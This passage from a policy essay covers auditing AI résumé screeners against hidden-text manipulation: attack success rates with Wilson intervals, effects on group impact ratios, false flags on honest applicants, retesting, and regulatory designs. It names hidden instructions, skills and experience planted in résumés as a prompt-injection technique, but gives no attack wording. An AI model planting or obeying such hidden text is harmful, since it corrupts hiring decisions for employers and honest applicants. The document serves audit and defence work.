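| Honest résumés wrongly flagged | 6 of 300 in one group, 18 of 300 in another |

The attack success rate is 12 out of 300, or 4%. With another 300 pairs of the same kinds, the auditor might have found a somewhat different rate. A common formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

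where $\hat p$ is 0.04, $n$ is 300 and $z$ is 1.96. It gives a range of about 2.3% to 6.9%. The overall result is therefore compatible with a true rate on either side of 5%. If the auditor kept finding 4%, it would take about 1,800 pairs to bring the top of the range down to 5%.

In the breakdown, hidden experience worked 10 times out of 100, with a range of about 5.5% to 17.4%. That whole range is above the 5% maximum the vendor claimed for any kind of hidden text, so the audit refuted the claim even though the average looked acceptable.

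If none of the 300 copies had reached the shortlist, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and that limit would apply only to the three kinds of attack in the sample.

The unchanged résumés serve as a control. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some rejected résumés might reach the shortlist on a second try without any manipulation. If five had done so, only about seven of the 12 successes would be due to the hidden text.

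The interval also assumes 300 separate résumés. An auditor who made ten copies of each of 30 résumés would have the same number of pairs but much less information, because copies of the same résumé tend to succeed or fail together.

### Results for each group

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend comparing robustness across groups and checking whether a defence worsens other properties, such as fairness. In hiring, this suggests two calculations that New York's rule doesn't require.

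The first is to report impact ratios before and after manipulation, using the same version of the tool, to reveal changes like the fall from 0.85 to 0.75 in the earlier example. The auditor has to assume what share of each group manipulates their résumés, and could sensibly report several cases, such as nobody, 1% of each group and half of each group. Using the same share for both groups in each case avoids guessing which group cheats more, so any change in the ratio comes from how the tool responds to their documents and how close each group is to the cut-off.

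These ratios should use the employer's actual cut-off instead of New York's median, in line with the advice of Gerchick and colleagues. Suppose the median is 50 and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75. Hidden text that raises an applicant's score from 70 to 80 gets them an interview but doesn't change the share of their group that scores above the median.

The second calculation is the rate of false flags on honest applicants in each group. In the example record, the tool wrongly flagged 2% of honest applicants in one group and 6% in the other, a gap too large to attribute easily to chance. An ordinary impact ratio would still be close to parity, at 0.96, because 98% and 94% got through, even though honest applicants in the second group were three times as likely to be flagged.

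Testing a more accurate filter requires a larger sample. The rule-based detector used on hireEZ's files made so few mistakes that a sample of 300 would probably contain no false flags. If the employer has recorded each applicant's group, auditors could easily run such a filter on thousands of past applications and have people check the flagged ones.

### Retesting and incident reports

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend retesting at planned intervals and after important changes, such as a new model, retraining or the discovery of a new attack. One of their respondents cautioned against a full reassessment after every minor update. A workable compromise would be to rerun the existing 300 pairs automatically whenever the model changes, and to repeat the adaptive test once a year or whenever the rerun gives a clearly worse result. The yearly test would be needed even after good reruns, because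 they would show only that the old attacks still fail.

Many vendors rent their language model from another company, which may change it without much notice. After their survey, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement that the auditor identify components supplied by other companies, assess how a change in them could affect the tool, and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion. A standard could also require vendors to rent a fixed version of a model where one is available.

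Between audits, the vendor should keep logs of inputs, outputs, settings and model versions, and someone should be clearly responsible for investigating failures. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend both measures. A duty to report incidents to a regulator would go further, and would resemble the duty the EU already places on makers of the most powerful AI models.

An incident could be a vendor learning of a technique that got applicants shortlisted at a real employer. The report would give the version, the dates, the number of applications affected and the repair. The employer could then score the affected applications again without the hidden text and reconsider the people who lost places, provided there were logs to identify them.

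### Three ways to set the bar

The law still has to say what follows from a result. It could set a fixed pass mark, require disclosure without one, or require the vendor to justify a claim that the auditor tries to refute. The example record would lead to a different outcome under each:

| Approach | Outcome for 12 successes in 300 | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark of 5% overall | The tool passes | Vendors prepare for the expected attacks, or repeat the test until they pass |
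| Disclosure without a pass mark | The vendor publishes 4% and may do nothing else | Vendors run weak tests, and nobody acts on the results |
| Justified claim of at most 5% for each kind of hidden text | The vendor must repair the tool or withdraw the claim | Vendors claim so little that nobody can refute it |

A pass mark is easy to understand, which helps a small employer that can't judge a technical report. But the number of successes depends partly on luck. A tool with a true success rate of 6% would pass a 300-pair test with a 5% limit a little over a quarter of the time. If the vendor could hire three auditors in turn and publish only the best result, it would have a better than even chance of passing. Gerchick and colleagues call for measures against such "opinion shopping". Registering each audit before it starts would make opinion shopping harder.

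Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies not to mandate a single test, metric or threshold, because the right choice depends on the system and its use. A 4% attack success rate might be tolerable when a recruiter opens every shortlisted file and unacceptable when the software rejects applicants on its own.

Requiring disclosure avoids setting a threshold before anyone knows what is achievable. But disclosure can fail, as it has in New York, where employers don't have to act on a bad ratio and enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that auditors reach a stated conclusion under published guidelines, as financial auditors do. Both would help with robustness results, since few employers could tell whether a result of 4% was good.

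The third approach has a model in British cybersecurity. *Making principles based assurance a reality*, from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes assessments that are built from claims, arguments and evidence and end in a statement of risk instead of a statement of compliance. In place of a conventional standard, the NCSC uses a document that describes an ideal state and breaks it down into claims that are easier to support with evidence.

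For a résumé screener, the ideal might be that text invisible to a recruiter has no effect on the score. The vendor could claim that the file converter removes such text, argue that the model cannot respond to words it never receives, and offer test files as evidence. The auditor would then look for a file whose hidden text the converter fails to remove.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, which looks for the system's weakest behaviour within the threat model. One valid counterexample disproves a guarantee that covers every case, but disproving a claim about a rate, such as the 5% claim, takes enough failures to show that the true rate is higher. The paper also distinguishes how severe failures are from how widely they occur. An audit of a screener should report both, because a single hidden word that changes a decision is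 more worrying than three pages of hidden text that do the same.

A vendor could defeat this approach by claiming only that its tool resists ten listed instructions, then presenting success on those ten as proof of security. The regulator should therefore set a minimum scope for the claim, which for résumé screeners would cover at least hidden instructions, skills and experience. The regulator would also need staff who can recognise a poor argument, and New York's enforcement agency has said it lacked expertise in AI.

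The best starting point seems to be requiring vendors to justify a robustness claim that covers a minimum scope, with the results published. This lets auditors look for new weaknesses and gives vendors a specific claim to defend. After a few years of published results, the regulator would know what good tools can achieve and could add a pass mark for the most common attacks.

### Objections to mandatory testing

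Cost is a serious concern for small employers. Rhea and colleagues paid about $3,000 for access to two products, not counting months of skilled work. The vendor should therefore pay for the main test and share the result with its customers. If a full audit cost $60,000, a vendor with 300 customers could recover that by charging each $200. An employer would need its own test only if it changed the tool substantially or built one itself.

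This would still burden small vendors more than large ones. In Owotogbe and colleagues' study, one respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and another proposed requirements that rise with risk. A tool that only sorts files for a recruiter might need just the stability test, while one that rejects thousands of applicants would need the full audit.

A second objection is that publishing the results would teach applicants how to cheat. The public report could leave out the wording of the attacks and give only the success rate for each broad kind of manipulation, while the vendor and regulator receive the attack files. Applicants could still learn from the broad results that hidden experience works better than hidden skills, so the regulator could delay publication briefly while the vendor fixes the tool. Keeping the results secret permanently would be worse, because employers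 would keep buying the tool without knowing about the weakness.

Vendors may also tune their tools to the test, as carmakers did with emissions tests. Replacing part of the test each year would make this harder and still allow some comparison over time. If 100 of the 300 pairs came from the previous year and 200 were new, and all 12 successes were among the new ones, the vendor would have fixed the known tricks, but the new ones would still work 6% of the time.

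Firms may also tailor what an auditor sees. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) found that a larger audit budget reduces this problem but does not end it.

The design should account above all for the objection that a test for manipulation could punish honest people. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models improved the wording of people's résumé summaries without changing their experience or qualifications. The models still tended to favour text they had revised over the human originals.

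If a standard counted it as a successful attack when AI polishing raised a truthful résumé's score, vendors could improve their results by marking down résumés that looked polished. That would penalise people for getting help with their writing, including many who are applying in a second language. Honest rewriting belongs in the stability test, where a large change in score counts against the tool and has no consequences for the applicant. The standard should also bar vendors from meeting a robustness claim by rejecting or marking down truthful, visible text.
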